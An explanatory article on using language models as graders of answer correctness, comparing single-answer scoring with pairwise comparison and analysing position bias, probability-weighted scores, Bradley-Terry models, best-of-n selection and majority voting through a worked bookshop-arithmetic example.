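# Language models as graders of correctness: scoring one answer, comparing two, and combining repeated verdicts

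## How a language model grades an answer

In language model evaluation, a judge is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate an answer, usually one that another model wrote. This practice is called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). Free text is hard for a simple program to mark. A short program can mark a multiple-choice test by matching letters, but "280", "$280.00" and a page of working that ends in "two hundred and eighty" all give the same answer, and a program that compares strings will mark at least two of them wrong. People can mark such answers, but they are slow and must be paid. Developers therefore use judges for much of the marking. Judges now produce benchmark scores, supply the reward signal for training new models, and pick which of several drafts reaches a user.

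The two main grading formats got their standard form in 2023, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chat assistants, and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to grade the replies. GPT-4 either scored a single reply from 1 to 10 or picked the better of two. Excluding ties, its pairwise choices agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both formats are still in use, although GPT-4 is long obsolete.

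### A bookshop question

One of GPT-4's mistakes in that study was on a problem about the total price of some books. Benjamin buys five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each, so he pays 100 + 90 + 90 = $280. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two wrong answers, $115 and $295, and it graded $295 as correct. Its explanation included the sum 100 + 90 + 90 but gave the total as 295. GPT-4 got $280 when it was given the same question without the two answers.

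Now add a correct answer with no frills, and give the $295 answer a more assured manner. That leaves three answers to grade:

- the terse answer: "280."
- the confident answer: "The total is definitely $295. The novels come to $100, the history books to $90 and the philosophy books to $90, and adding these up carefully gives $295."
- the low answer: "The total cost was $115."

### What goes into the prompt

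A judge's prompt contains the question, the answer or answers, and a criterion. It also specifies the format of the reply so that a program can find the verdict. Zheng and colleagues' prompt for grading single answers requires a short explanation followed by a rating in double square brackets. *Generative Verifiers* (2024), a paper on training models to check solutions, uses a much simpler prompt, in which the only instruction after the problem and solution is "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?"

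The most important optional addition to the prompt, mentioned in *No Free Labels* (2025), is a reference answer, a known correct answer that the judge can compare with the candidate. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared a plain prompt with prompts that added a reference answer, worked examples of past verdicts, or a rubric (a written marking scheme). Their judges were small Qwen 3 models, which had to pick the better of two answers. On reasoning questions, the 4-billion-parameter model was right 77% of the time with the plain prompt and 86% with a reference answer. When it reasoned at length before its verdict, without a reference answer, it was right 96% of the time.

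With a reference answer of "$280" in the prompt, a judge facing the bookshop question only has to notice that 295 is a different number, rather than do the sum or check somebody else's. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of a reference on ten maths questions, showing GPT-4 the two answers to each in both orders. GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20 trials with the default prompt, in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and in 3 when the prompt included a reference. The reference was GPT-4's own answer, produced earlier without seeing the candidates, so it could have been wrong. It still helped, apparently because GPT-4 tended to copy the candidates' mistakes when it solved a problem with their answers in view.

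### One answer at a time

In pointwise grading the prompt contains one answer, and the judge returns a verdict or a score for that answer alone.

A binary verdict is either correct or incorrect. An accurate judge passes the terse answer and fails the other two. Passing the confident answer is a false acceptance, while failing the terse one, perhaps because it shows no working, is a false rejection. Accuracy alone doesn't show which of these errors a judge makes. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate but catches none of the 10 incorrect answers.

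A graded score puts the answer on a scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. In the metric from *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for example, the model compares the answer with a reference answer and gives 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match, or 4 for an exact match. It does this twice, with prompts that present the reference and the candidate in different orders. The final score is the average of the two marks divided by 4, so marks of 4 and 2 give 0.75.

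The confident answer's working is right up to the last step. On such a scale, a schoolteacher might well give it half marks, but somebody who only wants to know what Benjamin paid would give it nothing. The instruction therefore has to include a rule on whether correct working gets partial credit. If the scores are to be turned into passes and fails, somebody also has to choose a cut-off.

### Two answers at once

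In pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two answers to the same question, and the judge returns the better one, or a tie if the prompt allows ties. There are three possible pairs with three answers and 45 with ten. For the bookshop question, a good judge picks the terse answer over both the confident one and the low one.

The remaining pair is the one that tripped up GPT-4. Both answers are wrong, and the permitted replies are "A", "B" and "tie". If correctness is the only criterion then a tie is the right reply, but two correct answers would get a tie as well, so the verdict alone doesn't reveal that Benjamin's total is still missing. (Much of the argument over which format suits correctness starts here.)

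Pointwise and pairwise grading can be combined. One way is to compare two pointwise scores and pick the answer with the higher one, as Zheng and colleagues did to check single-answer scores against human choices between pairs. Another is to give the judge both answers in one prompt and have it score each. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) call this pairwise scoring in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, to distinguish it from pairwise ranking, where the judge only names a winner.

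Judges are sensitive to the order of the two answers in a prompt. Position bias is the tendency to favour the answer in a particular place. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each question, then ran each comparison in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so in 24%, and in 75% it chose whichever answer came first. This was a harsh test, since people couldn't always tell the answers apart either. On a set of pairs with a known better answer, Jayarao and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 kept its verdict when the order was swapped in 83% of cases without explicit reasoning and 91% with it.

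The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and to count a win only if the same answer wins both times. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, the comparison counts as a tie. This method doubles the number of calls and produces ties that don't mean the answers are equally good.

### Three ways to read off a score

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every token it could write next, then selects one. So the written verdict shows only which token the model selected and leaves out the probabilities of all the possible tokens.

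Most people use only the verdict the model writes. This works with any model, and when the model always selects the most likely token, the written score is the one with the highest probability.

For a yes/no question one can instead read the probability of "yes". Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, add up the probabilities of all the tokens that amount to a yes, do the same for no, and compute

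p(yes) = P(yes tokens) / [P(yes tokens) + P(no tokens)].

If "Yes" has probability 0.60, "yes" 0.03, "No" 0.25 and "no" 0.02, then p(yes) is 0.63 / 0.90, or 0.70. The written verdict, which Gulati and Wunder call a one-bit degradation of this number, is "yes" for both 0.51 and 0.99.

For a graded score, the counterpart is the probability-weighted mean. Multiply each score on the scale by its probability and add up the products:

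mean score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + K × P(K), where K is the top of the scale.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which a judge scored two short stories. The judge's most likely score was 5 for both, a tie, but its mean scores were 3.84 and 3.31, so the story with the higher mean wins.

Suppose a judge graded the three bookshop answers and gave these readings:

| Reading | Terse ($280) | Confident ($295) | Low ($115) |
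|---|---|---|---|
| Written yes/no verdict | correct | correct | incorrect |
| p(yes) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Written score, 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Weighted mean, 1 to 5 | 4.65 | 3.90 | 1.25 |

The mean of 3.90 comes from probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.40 on the scores from 1 to 5. On the written readings, this judge falsely accepts the confident answer and can't separate it from the terse one. The finer readings do separate them, and a cut-off of 0.8 on p(yes) would fail the confident answer. But this judge happened to rate the right answer higher. If the confident answer had got a p(yes) of 0.95 and the terse one 0.70, the finer readings would have shown the wrong preference more precisely, and any cut-off that passed the right answer would also have passed the wrong one.

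On actual data, the mean score is usually more accurate than the likeliest score. Wang and colleagues compared the two in 120 combinations of judge, format and dataset, and the mean was more accurate in 92. When GPT-4o scored single answers to reasoning questions without first writing an explanation, using the mean raised its accuracy at identifying the better of two answers from 80% to 88%. They attribute most of the gap to ties. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found that the mean tracked human ratings better than the likeliest score in most of their runs. They also tried five scales, from 1–3 up to 1–100, and each was best for some combination of judge and dataset, so none is a safe default.

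The mean doesn't show how a judge's probability is spread across scores. A judge that puts all its probability on 4 and a judge that splits it 25/50/25 over 3, 4 and 5 both have a mean of 4. Using the mean also helps less when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because most of its probability is on one score by the time it gives the verdict. Wang and colleagues found that an explanation cut the spread of GPT-4o's single-answer scores to well under half of what it was without one. Judges that reason at length before every verdict probably gain less from the mean, though the experiment covered only brief explanations.

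*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) extracts score probabilities by finding the first token in the reply that is a valid score, looking up the log probabilities that the provider's interface lists for the alternatives at that position, converting them into probabilities, and rescaling these to sum to one. For example, if the interface lists "5" at −0.51 and "4" at −1.20, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30, which rescale to 0.67 and 0.33 and give a mean score of 4.67. The interface in that study listed only five alternatives per position, and any score missing from the list was given a probability of zero.

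Some providers expose no usable probabilities. One can then run the judge repeatedly and count how often it gives each score. The evaluation in *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) used 20 runs at temperature 1, a setting at which the model draws tokens according to its unaltered probabilities. Twenty runs give a rough estimate, since a score with a 2% chance of appearing will be missing from about two out of three such batches. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead asked every judge for a graded score and applied the cut-off themselves, which gave them an adjustable threshold whatever the vendor exposed.

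### Correctness and preference

People can differ over which answer they like, but whether $280 is the right total depends only on the question. In their pairwise prompt, Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, so accuracy is one of six criteria. A judge that followed this prompt faithfully could rank the confident answer above the terse one because the confident answer has more depth and far more detail. The 85% agreement with human experts is agreement about preference in this broad sense, and it doesn't measure how often GPT-4 could spot a wrong sum.

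A distractor is a feature of an answer that is irrelevant to the criterion, such as the word "definitely" in the confident answer when the criterion is correctness. The same feature can be relevant under another criterion. Visible working doesn't make a total more correct, but it helps a pupil who wants to learn the method. Under Chen and colleagues' definitions, a change of tone should change the verdict when the judge is assessing tone, but not when it is assessing whether a claim goes beyond its evidence.

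### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far a judge's verdicts repeat when it grades the same item again. Validity is how far they match the truth. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) connects the pair to two kinds of measurement error: random error damages reliability, and systematic error damages validity. A judge that passes the confident answer in 20 runs out of 20 is perfectly reliable on that item and wrong every time, and running it another 20 times won't help. (Repetition can only average away the random part.)

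Chen and colleagues compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They tested seven judges on scientific claims, making some edits that should change the verdict and some that shouldn't. With cut-offs that kept the verdict the same after about 94% of the harmless edits, it changed after only 32% of the edits that altered what the claim asserted. A judge can therefore give consistent verdicts under rewording, which is a stricter test than repeating a verdict on identical text, and still miss most changes to what a claim asserts.

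The literature doesn't use these words carefully. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses "reliability" to cover accuracy and position bias as well. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) separates the ideas, first checking whether a judge is consistent across variations of the prompt and only then whether it agrees with people.

### Picking one answer from several

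Best-of-n selection means generating n answers to one question and keeping the one that the judge rates highest, with a random draw if several share the top score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measures success by recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best pick − random pick),

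where each term is the average quality of the answers picked that way.

If a correct bookshop answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, a random pick is worth 1/3 on average and the best pick is worth 1. The written scores in the table tie the terse and confident answers at 5, so choosing between them is a coin toss worth 1/2 on average, and recovery is (1/2 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3), or 25%. The weighted means come from the same judge and the same probabilities, but they put the terse answer alone on top, so recovery is 100%.

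Such ties are common even on scales with many possible scores. Landesberg asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100 and got only about 20 distinct values.

Selecting the best answer to a question depends only on the order of the scores. If the judge scored all three bookshop answers 0.2 points too high, the terse answer would still have the highest weighted mean. But with a pass mark of 4, the same error would raise the confident answer from 3.90 to 4.10, and it would pass.

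## What a score and a comparison can each tell about correctness

A judge that only compares answers doesn't score them, so it can't pass a wrong answer by scoring it a little too high. It also has no pass mark to apply. Psychologists and statisticians worked out what comparisons can and can't measure decades before language models were used to make them.

### The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models

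In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a model of how people compare things, such as the weights of two objects. In its simplest version, each item has a quality, a single number that nobody observes directly. Somebody comparing A with B, whose qualities are a and b, perceives the difference a − b plus random noise, and picks A if the result is above zero. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, A wins with probability Φ((a − b)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

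The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, puts a logistic curve in place of the normal one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

When the two qualities are equal, A wins half the time. A lead of 1 in quality gives A a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%.

In practice, people collect a judge's comparisons and use a program to find the qualities that, under the model, make those results most likely. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with language models as judges, fitting either the judge's choices or its probabilities. It first averages the results from the two orders to reduce position bias. If a judge gives A an 80% chance when A comes first and a 50% chance when B comes first, the average is 65%, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.6 for A.

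Suppose the fitted qualities of the bookshop answers are 2 for the terse one, 0 for the confident one and −2 for the low one. Qualities of 102, 100 and 98 predict exactly the same results, because adding 100 to each leaves the differences between them unchanged. The same holds for any other constant, and for Thurstone's model too. So no number of comparisons can show where on the scale "correct" begins. A judge that picks the total closer to the truth could produce the same wins and losses from $285, $295 and $115, all of which are wrong.

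The fitting program still has to output numbers, so it needs a convention for choosing them. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) makes the qualities add up to zero. Unless all the answers tie, some then get a positive quality even if every answer is wrong, so a positive quality doesn't mean that an answer is correct.

Shah and colleagues also require a chain of comparisons linking every item to every other. Without one, each separate group of items has its own unknown constant. When a judge marks answers, it normally compares two answers to the same question, so the answers to each question form a separate group. The comparisons therefore can't show whether an answer with a quality of 2 on the bookshop question is more likely to be right than an answer with a quality of 1 on another question.

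Reward models, which give answers a numerical score, have the same problem when their training data consist of comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, shows that such training is logistic regression on differences between rewards for the same prompt. The output looks like a pointwise score, but the training data don't determine its zero point. The text therefore recommends checking a reward model on fresh pairs and on its effects in use, rather than reading its raw score as an absolute measure.

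### The argument for grading one answer at a time

The case for pointwise grading of correctness has three premises:

1. Whether an answer is correct depends on the question and on that answer. Other people's answers make no difference.
2. A comparison returns only an order: one answer is better, or the two are level.
3. Any such order could come from two right answers or from two wrong ones.

A comparison can't show that both answers are right or that both are wrong. Finding out whether a particular answer is correct requires a verdict on that answer.

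An answer to a sum is right or wrong regardless of what anyone else answered. A pupil who wrote $295 wants to know whether it is right, and learning that somebody else wrote $115 doesn't help. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests judges on people's written maths solutions, gives rubric-based grading and educational feedback as examples of work that needs absolute judgements.

To see how much the missing information matters, suppose that 30% of answers are correct and a judge that never errs compares two answers drawn at random.

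| The pair contains | Share of pairs | The winner is |
|---|---|---|
| two right answers | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | right |
| one right and one wrong | 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% | right |
| two wrong answers | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | wrong |

A judge that compares two answers without making mistakes still picks a wrong one in 49% of pairs, because in those pairs both answers are wrong. Picking at random would give a wrong answer 70% of the time. A perfect pointwise judge would also find a right answer in only 51% of pairs, but it would fail both answers in the other 49%, and somebody could then generate a new one or ask a person.

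Only 42% of the pairs contain one right answer and one wrong one. In the other 58%, a judge that must name a winner has to choose on something other than correctness, such as clarity or tone. Allowing ties removes that arbitrary choice, but a tie doesn't show whether both answers are right or both are wrong. Of every 58 ties, 49 would be between two wrong answers and 9 between two right ones.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they depend on the two answers being independent. A model's two attempts at the same question tend to be both right or both wrong. In the extreme case, a model always gets the same 30% of questions right and the rest wrong. No pair then has one right and one wrong answer, so the winner is wrong 70% of the time however good the judge is. In real cases, the winner is wrong somewhere between 49% and 70% of the time.

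Generating more answers helps a perfect judge if the attempts are independent, since ten attempts would all be wrong only 3% of the time. An imperfect judge can do worse with more answers. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that false acceptances in ordinary best-of-n selection more than doubled as n rose from 1 to 32, probably because a larger batch is more likely to contain a bad answer that the judge scores too highly.

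Rho and Lee's remedy is to add a fixed point to the comparisons. The people who label the data may reject every answer on offer, and the model treats this "outside option" as one more competitor, with a quality of zero. An answer's score is then

R = log(probability of choosing the answer / probability of rejecting them all).

If labellers choose an answer 60% of the time and reject everything 20% of the time, R is log 3, or about 1.1, and the answer counts as acceptable. If R is negative, the answer is unacceptable. The threshold can differ between prompts, since people tolerate more flaws in a poem than in an arithmetic answer. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had a label for "neither response is valid", but according to Rho and Lee its makers used the label only to decide which examples to exclude.

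A pairwise judge can have a similar option if its prompt allows the reply "neither is correct". To use that reply properly, the judge has to check each answer against the question, which is pointwise grading inside a pairwise prompt. An ordinary tie doesn't show that neither answer is correct. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) names the two standard extensions of the Bradley-Terry model to ties, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970). In both, the chance of a tie depends on the gap between the answers' qualities, so adding the same constant to every quality still leaves the probabilities unchanged.

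### The judge's scale may drift

The argument above assumed a judge that never errs. Real judges do, and one objection is that they err more when they have to use an absolute scale. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) describes a lenient human reviewer who scores every paper between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one who scores every paper between 0 and 0.4. If each reads a different paper, the higher score may reflect only which reviewer gave it. A language model could similarly be lenient on one question and strict on another.

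Landesberg splits each score into a baseline for the question and a deviation for the particular answer. In his main dataset, 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between questions. The same was true of 81% of the variation in the reference labels, so not all of the variation in the scores between questions is drift. Any drift in the baseline has no effect on a choice between two answers to one question, because both answers share that baseline.

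Subtracting the scores of two answers to the same question cancels such an offset, even if the judge scored them separately. The objection therefore counts against using one pass mark for all questions, but it is a much weaker reason to stop scoring answers separately when the aim is to pick the best one. A pairwise prompt helps only if the judge's standard also shifts between separate calls on the same question. An offset specific to one answer, such as a bonus for sounding certain, remains in both formats.

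A drifting scale doesn't make scores worthless either. Wang and Shah proved that scores can carry information beyond each reviewer's ranking even when the reviewers' scales are unknown, contrary to what many people had assumed. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better of two papers 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. Each reviewer reads one paper, assigned by coin toss. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the better paper has the higher score. If the strict reviewer gets it, the scores are 0.3 and 0.7, and the worse paper has the higher score. Always trusting the higher score is therefore right half the time. But the gap is 0.8 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, so it helps to trust the higher score more often when the gap is large. Wang and Shah pick the higher-scored paper with probability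 (1 + w)/2, where w grows with the gap. With w = gap/(1 + gap), their method is right 54% of the time in this example.

They show that the method does better than a coin toss for any pair of scales, as long as each reviewer gives better papers higher scores. The margin can be tiny, and the proof relies on the random assignment, which questions and answers don't have. The result concerns what information scores contain, and I doubt many people would use the method to mark exams.

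Scoring may also be noisier than comparing. Two scores imply an order, so they should carry at least as much information as a comparison, but only if both methods are equally noisy. Shah and colleagues tested this on people in seven online tasks, randomly assigning workers to give numbers or to compare. When workers estimated how much of a box a circle filled, the orders implied by their numbers were wrong 17% of the time, versus 6% for workers who compared circles directly. Comparing was less noisy in six of the seven tasks and faster in all of them. Under the paper's models, error shrinks at the same rate in both formats as judgements accumulate, so the choice between them depends on how noisy a single judgement is.

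*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) reports similar evidence for language models. Six models estimated how hard medical exam questions were, by rating each from 0 to 100 and by comparing pairs. The best model's comparisons correlated with real difficulty at 0.42 on one exam and 0.44 on another, against 0.35 and 0.41 for its ratings. But the comparisons used about 40 calls per question, while the ratings used one. With five comparisons per question, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.40, higher than for the ratings on the first exam but not on the second.

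Comparison also helps more with judging difficulty than with judging correctness, because a question's difficulty depends on the group of candidates answering it. The models had little information about that group, so they had no obvious way to decide how hard a question should be to score 70 out of 100. Whether a total is right or wrong doesn't depend on the candidates.

### Two answers in view

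A second answer can also help the judge locate mistakes. Language models often overlook a mistake in a solution but can recognise it once they know where it is. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) therefore uses a pairwise prompt that tells the judge to find each point where two solutions diverge and decide which is right.

When the confident bookshop answer is shown next to one with the same three subtotals but a total of $280, the two differ only on 100 + 90 + 90, so the judge can go straight to that addition. A judge that sees the confident answer alone has to check all of it. Comparison fails where both solutions contain the same mistake, because they don't differ there. A wrong answer can also mislead the judge about the one beside it, as when GPT-4 accepted an answer of $295 shown next to one of $115.

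Zhao and colleagues' test of the comparison task also guarantees that at least one of the two responses is correct. This makes the task easier, because a judge that finds a fatal error in one response can pick the other without checking it. In ordinary use there is no such guarantee, so an error in one response is not evidence that the other is correct.

Their full system uses both formats. It collects up to 50 yes/no verdicts on each candidate and averages them. It compares the three leading candidates only if their scores are within 5% of each other and they disagree on the final answer. These candidates already have good pointwise scores, so a pair of them is more likely than a random pair to contain one correct and one incorrect answer.

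A comparison can return more than an order. In pairwise scoring, the judge grades both answers, so it can report that both are wrong. For example, it can give zero to each of two wrong answers, $295 and $115, while still seeing where they differ.

Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Knockout LLM Assessment*, got mixed results with this format. They ran answers through a knockout tournament and averaged each answer's grades across rounds to get its final score. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and grades averaged over both orders of each pair, correlation with experts' grades on university exam answers rose from 0.62 for answers graded alone to 0.65. On translations, it fell from 0.40 to 0.27. Some of the exam gain may come from averaging several grades.

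Deciding whether an answer is correct requires an absolute verdict, but the judge may reach that verdict better with another answer in view. The risk is that the other answer affects the grade. If $295 gets 2 out of 10 beside $280 and 6 out of 10 beside $115, the grade depends partly on the other answer, which has no bearing on whether $295 is correct.

### Ties and cycles

Binary verdicts can sort answers into only two groups, and a scale from 1 to 5 can sort them into only five. Answers in the same group tie, even if the judge could have separated them in a direct comparison. Landesberg found far fewer ties when GPT-5 compared pairs than when it scored answers one by one. Experiments usually penalize ties. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), for example, counts a tie as half a correct choice, the same as the average score from a coin toss.

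Some ties don't affect correctness. If two answers are both right, picking one at random still gives a right answer, and a finer scale would only rank them on something other than correctness. A tie matters when the judge passes both a right answer and a wrong one. Comparing the two answers may break that tie, and so may a finer score such as p(yes), the probability the judge assigns to "yes".

One fault specific to comparisons is that a judge can be intransitive, meaning it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Qian and colleagues call this a cycle, and define the cycle rate as the share of triples of items that form one. A judge that chose by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triples on average, since 2 of the 8 possible sets of results are cyclic.

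Suppose a grader prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of qualities can match all three verdicts, because a > b > c > a is impossible. Each answer has one win and one loss, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns all three the same quality. In a knockout, the winner depends on the draw, because whichever answer sits out the first round wins the tournament. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B advances and loses to A.

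Separate scores can't form a cycle, because numbers always have an order, but this doesn't make them more accurate. A judge could score the bookshop answers 1, 3 and 5 in the wrong order and still be transitive. When comparisons form a cycle, it shows that something is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answers.

### Counting the calls

Scoring n answers takes n calls to the judge. Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2, and running each pair in both orders doubles that to n(n − 1).

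| Answers | Scores | Knockout, one order | All pairs, one order | All pairs, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | 120 | 240 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 4,950 | 9,900 |

The row for 16 matches SummEval, which has 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles. Qian and colleagues ran all 240 ordered comparisons per article, or 24,000 for each judge on each criterion. Scoring every summary once would take 1,600 calls. The comparisons therefore take 15 times as many calls, and they process more than 15 times as much text because each prompt contains two summaries.

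Some methods need fewer comparisons than judging every pair. A knockout needs only n − 1 matches, and sorting methods need on the order of n log n comparisons. Both assume transitivity, meaning that an answer which lost to B would also have lost to whatever beats B. A third method compares a sample of the pairs and fits the Bradley-Terry model to the results. With 10 to 15 comparisons per item, most of Xiong and colleagues' judges reached about 95% of the correlation they had with 40. This greatly reduces the number of comparisons for an exam with hundreds of questions, but does not reduce it at all for 16 answers, because each has only 15 possible opponents.

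Training multiplies this computation, because the judge has to grade new answers at every step. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training a model with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise one on the same hardware.

Pointwise verdicts also let a system stop generating answers early. If 30% of answers are correct and attempts are independent, a system with a perfect pointwise judge can stop after 3.3 answers on average, when it finds the first correct one. Rho and Lee similarly work in small batches, stopping as soon as an answer scores above their threshold. A judge that only ranks answers can identify the best one so far, but it can't signal when to stop.

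## What probability theory predicts for repeated verdicts

Comparing every pair of 16 answers in both orders takes 240 calls to the judge. The same number of calls could produce 15 separate verdicts on each answer. How much the extra verdicts help depends mainly on whether they are wrong on the same answers.

### Averaging scores

Suppose a judge scores each answer k times and somebody takes the mean. Let every score's error have variance s², and let the errors of any two scores for the same answer have correlation r. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances in it. Here there are k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of r·s². A mean divides the sum by k, which divides its variance by k², so

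variance of the mean = s²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

With r = 0 this is s²/k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. With r = 1 it stays at s² however many scores there are. For values of r in between, it levels off at r·s². Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale. Averaging five independent scores cuts this to 4.5 points. With r = 0.5, five scores cut it only to 7.7, and no number of scores gets it below about 7.1.

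To see where this floor comes from, split each error into two parts. One part belongs to the answer and returns in every run, such as the bonus a judge gives the confident bookshop answer for sounding sure. The other part changes from run to run. Call their variances V(item) and V(run), so that s² = V(item) + V(run). Two runs on the same answer share only the first part, so r = V(item)/s², and the formula becomes

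variance of the mean = V(item) + V(run)/k.

Averaging k verdicts divides the variance of the random error by k and leaves the systematic error unchanged. The floor r·s² equals V(item). A constant error, such as a judge scoring every answer five points too high, doesn't appear in the variance, and averaging doesn't remove it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

For yes/no verdicts, the classic result is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it two premises:

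1. Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on the probability that another is.
2. Competence: every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half.

If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting odd numbers only, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. For k voters it is

P(majority right) = sum over j > k/2 of C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k − j),

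where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k voters are right.

If three independent verdicts are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five verdicts, this rises to 83.7%. The two extra verdicts can change the majority only when the first three split two to one and the extra two both side with the minority. If p is the probability that each verdict is right, the extra two correct a wrong majority with probability 3p³(1 − p)² and overturn a right one with probability 3p²(1 − p)³. Corrections are more likely than errors when p is above one half, but adding verdicts makes the majority less accurate when p is below one half. For example, if each verdict is right 40% of the time, the majority of five is right only 31.7% of the time.

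Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, use the theorem to calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time would reach a correct majority with probability of about 0.99999999987. They take this as a sign that the premises are flawed, and they blame the assumption that votes are independent. In their example, a government asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and stops them from talking to each other. If the available figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the advisers will be wrong together. Five calls to one judge have even more in common than the advisers do, since the model, the prompt and the answer are all the same.

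The competence premise also requires a judge to be right more often than not on both correct and incorrect answers, not just on average across the two, as Zhang and Martinez (2025) point out in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. The smallest judge they tested, a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, accepted 79% of wrong answers and rejected about 12% of right ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it would be right about 55% of the time. If its verdicts were independent, a majority vote of five would accept 93% of the wrong answers, and overall accuracy would fall to about 53%.

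### When a judge is good at some items and bad at others

Separate runs of a judge on one fixed answer are independent, because each is a fresh draw from the same distribution. However, the judge's probability of being right differs from answer to answer, and on some answers it is below one half. When all the answers are pooled, the average probability is above one half, but the verdicts are no longer independent, since one wrong verdict is evidence that the answer is hard to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a tension between the premises of independence and competence, because the circumstances in which one is plausible tend to make the other implausible.

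If a judge is right 95% of the time on four fifths of items and 20% of the time on the rest, its single verdicts are right 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 80% of the time.

| Votes | Right on the easy items | Right on the hard items | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 10.4% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 5.8% | 81.1% |
| 9 | nearly 100% | 2.0% | 80.4% |
| limit | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

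If each verdict were independent and had an 80% chance of being right, a majority of five would be right 94.2% of the time. The actual figure is 81.1%. Voting corrects occasional errors on easy items, but it also removes occasional lucky verdicts on hard ones. After three votes, the second effect is larger, and accuracy falls back to 80%.

A later jury theorem, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, covers this kind of case with a weaker competence premise. For any margin, voters' chance of being right must be that far above one half at least as often as it is that far below. Majorities then still improve with size, but their accuracy levels off at the share of cases where voters are more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share where they are equally likely to be either. This formula gives the correct limit for the judge in the table, 80%. The judge's majorities don't improve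 steadily, though, because it breaks even the weaker premise. A fifth of its items have a 20% chance of a right verdict, and none have an 80% chance to balance them.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found this rise and fall in a real judge. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, judged whether coding agents' work met particular requirements. Compared with a single vote, three votes raised its score by 0.6 points and nine votes lowered it by 3.6. The five other models they tested all gained from nine votes. On the 19.8% of requirements where GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong, its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and zero with nine. The zero was guaranteed because Peng and colleagues selected those requirements using the same nine runs, but that selection doesn't affect the drop in the overall score.

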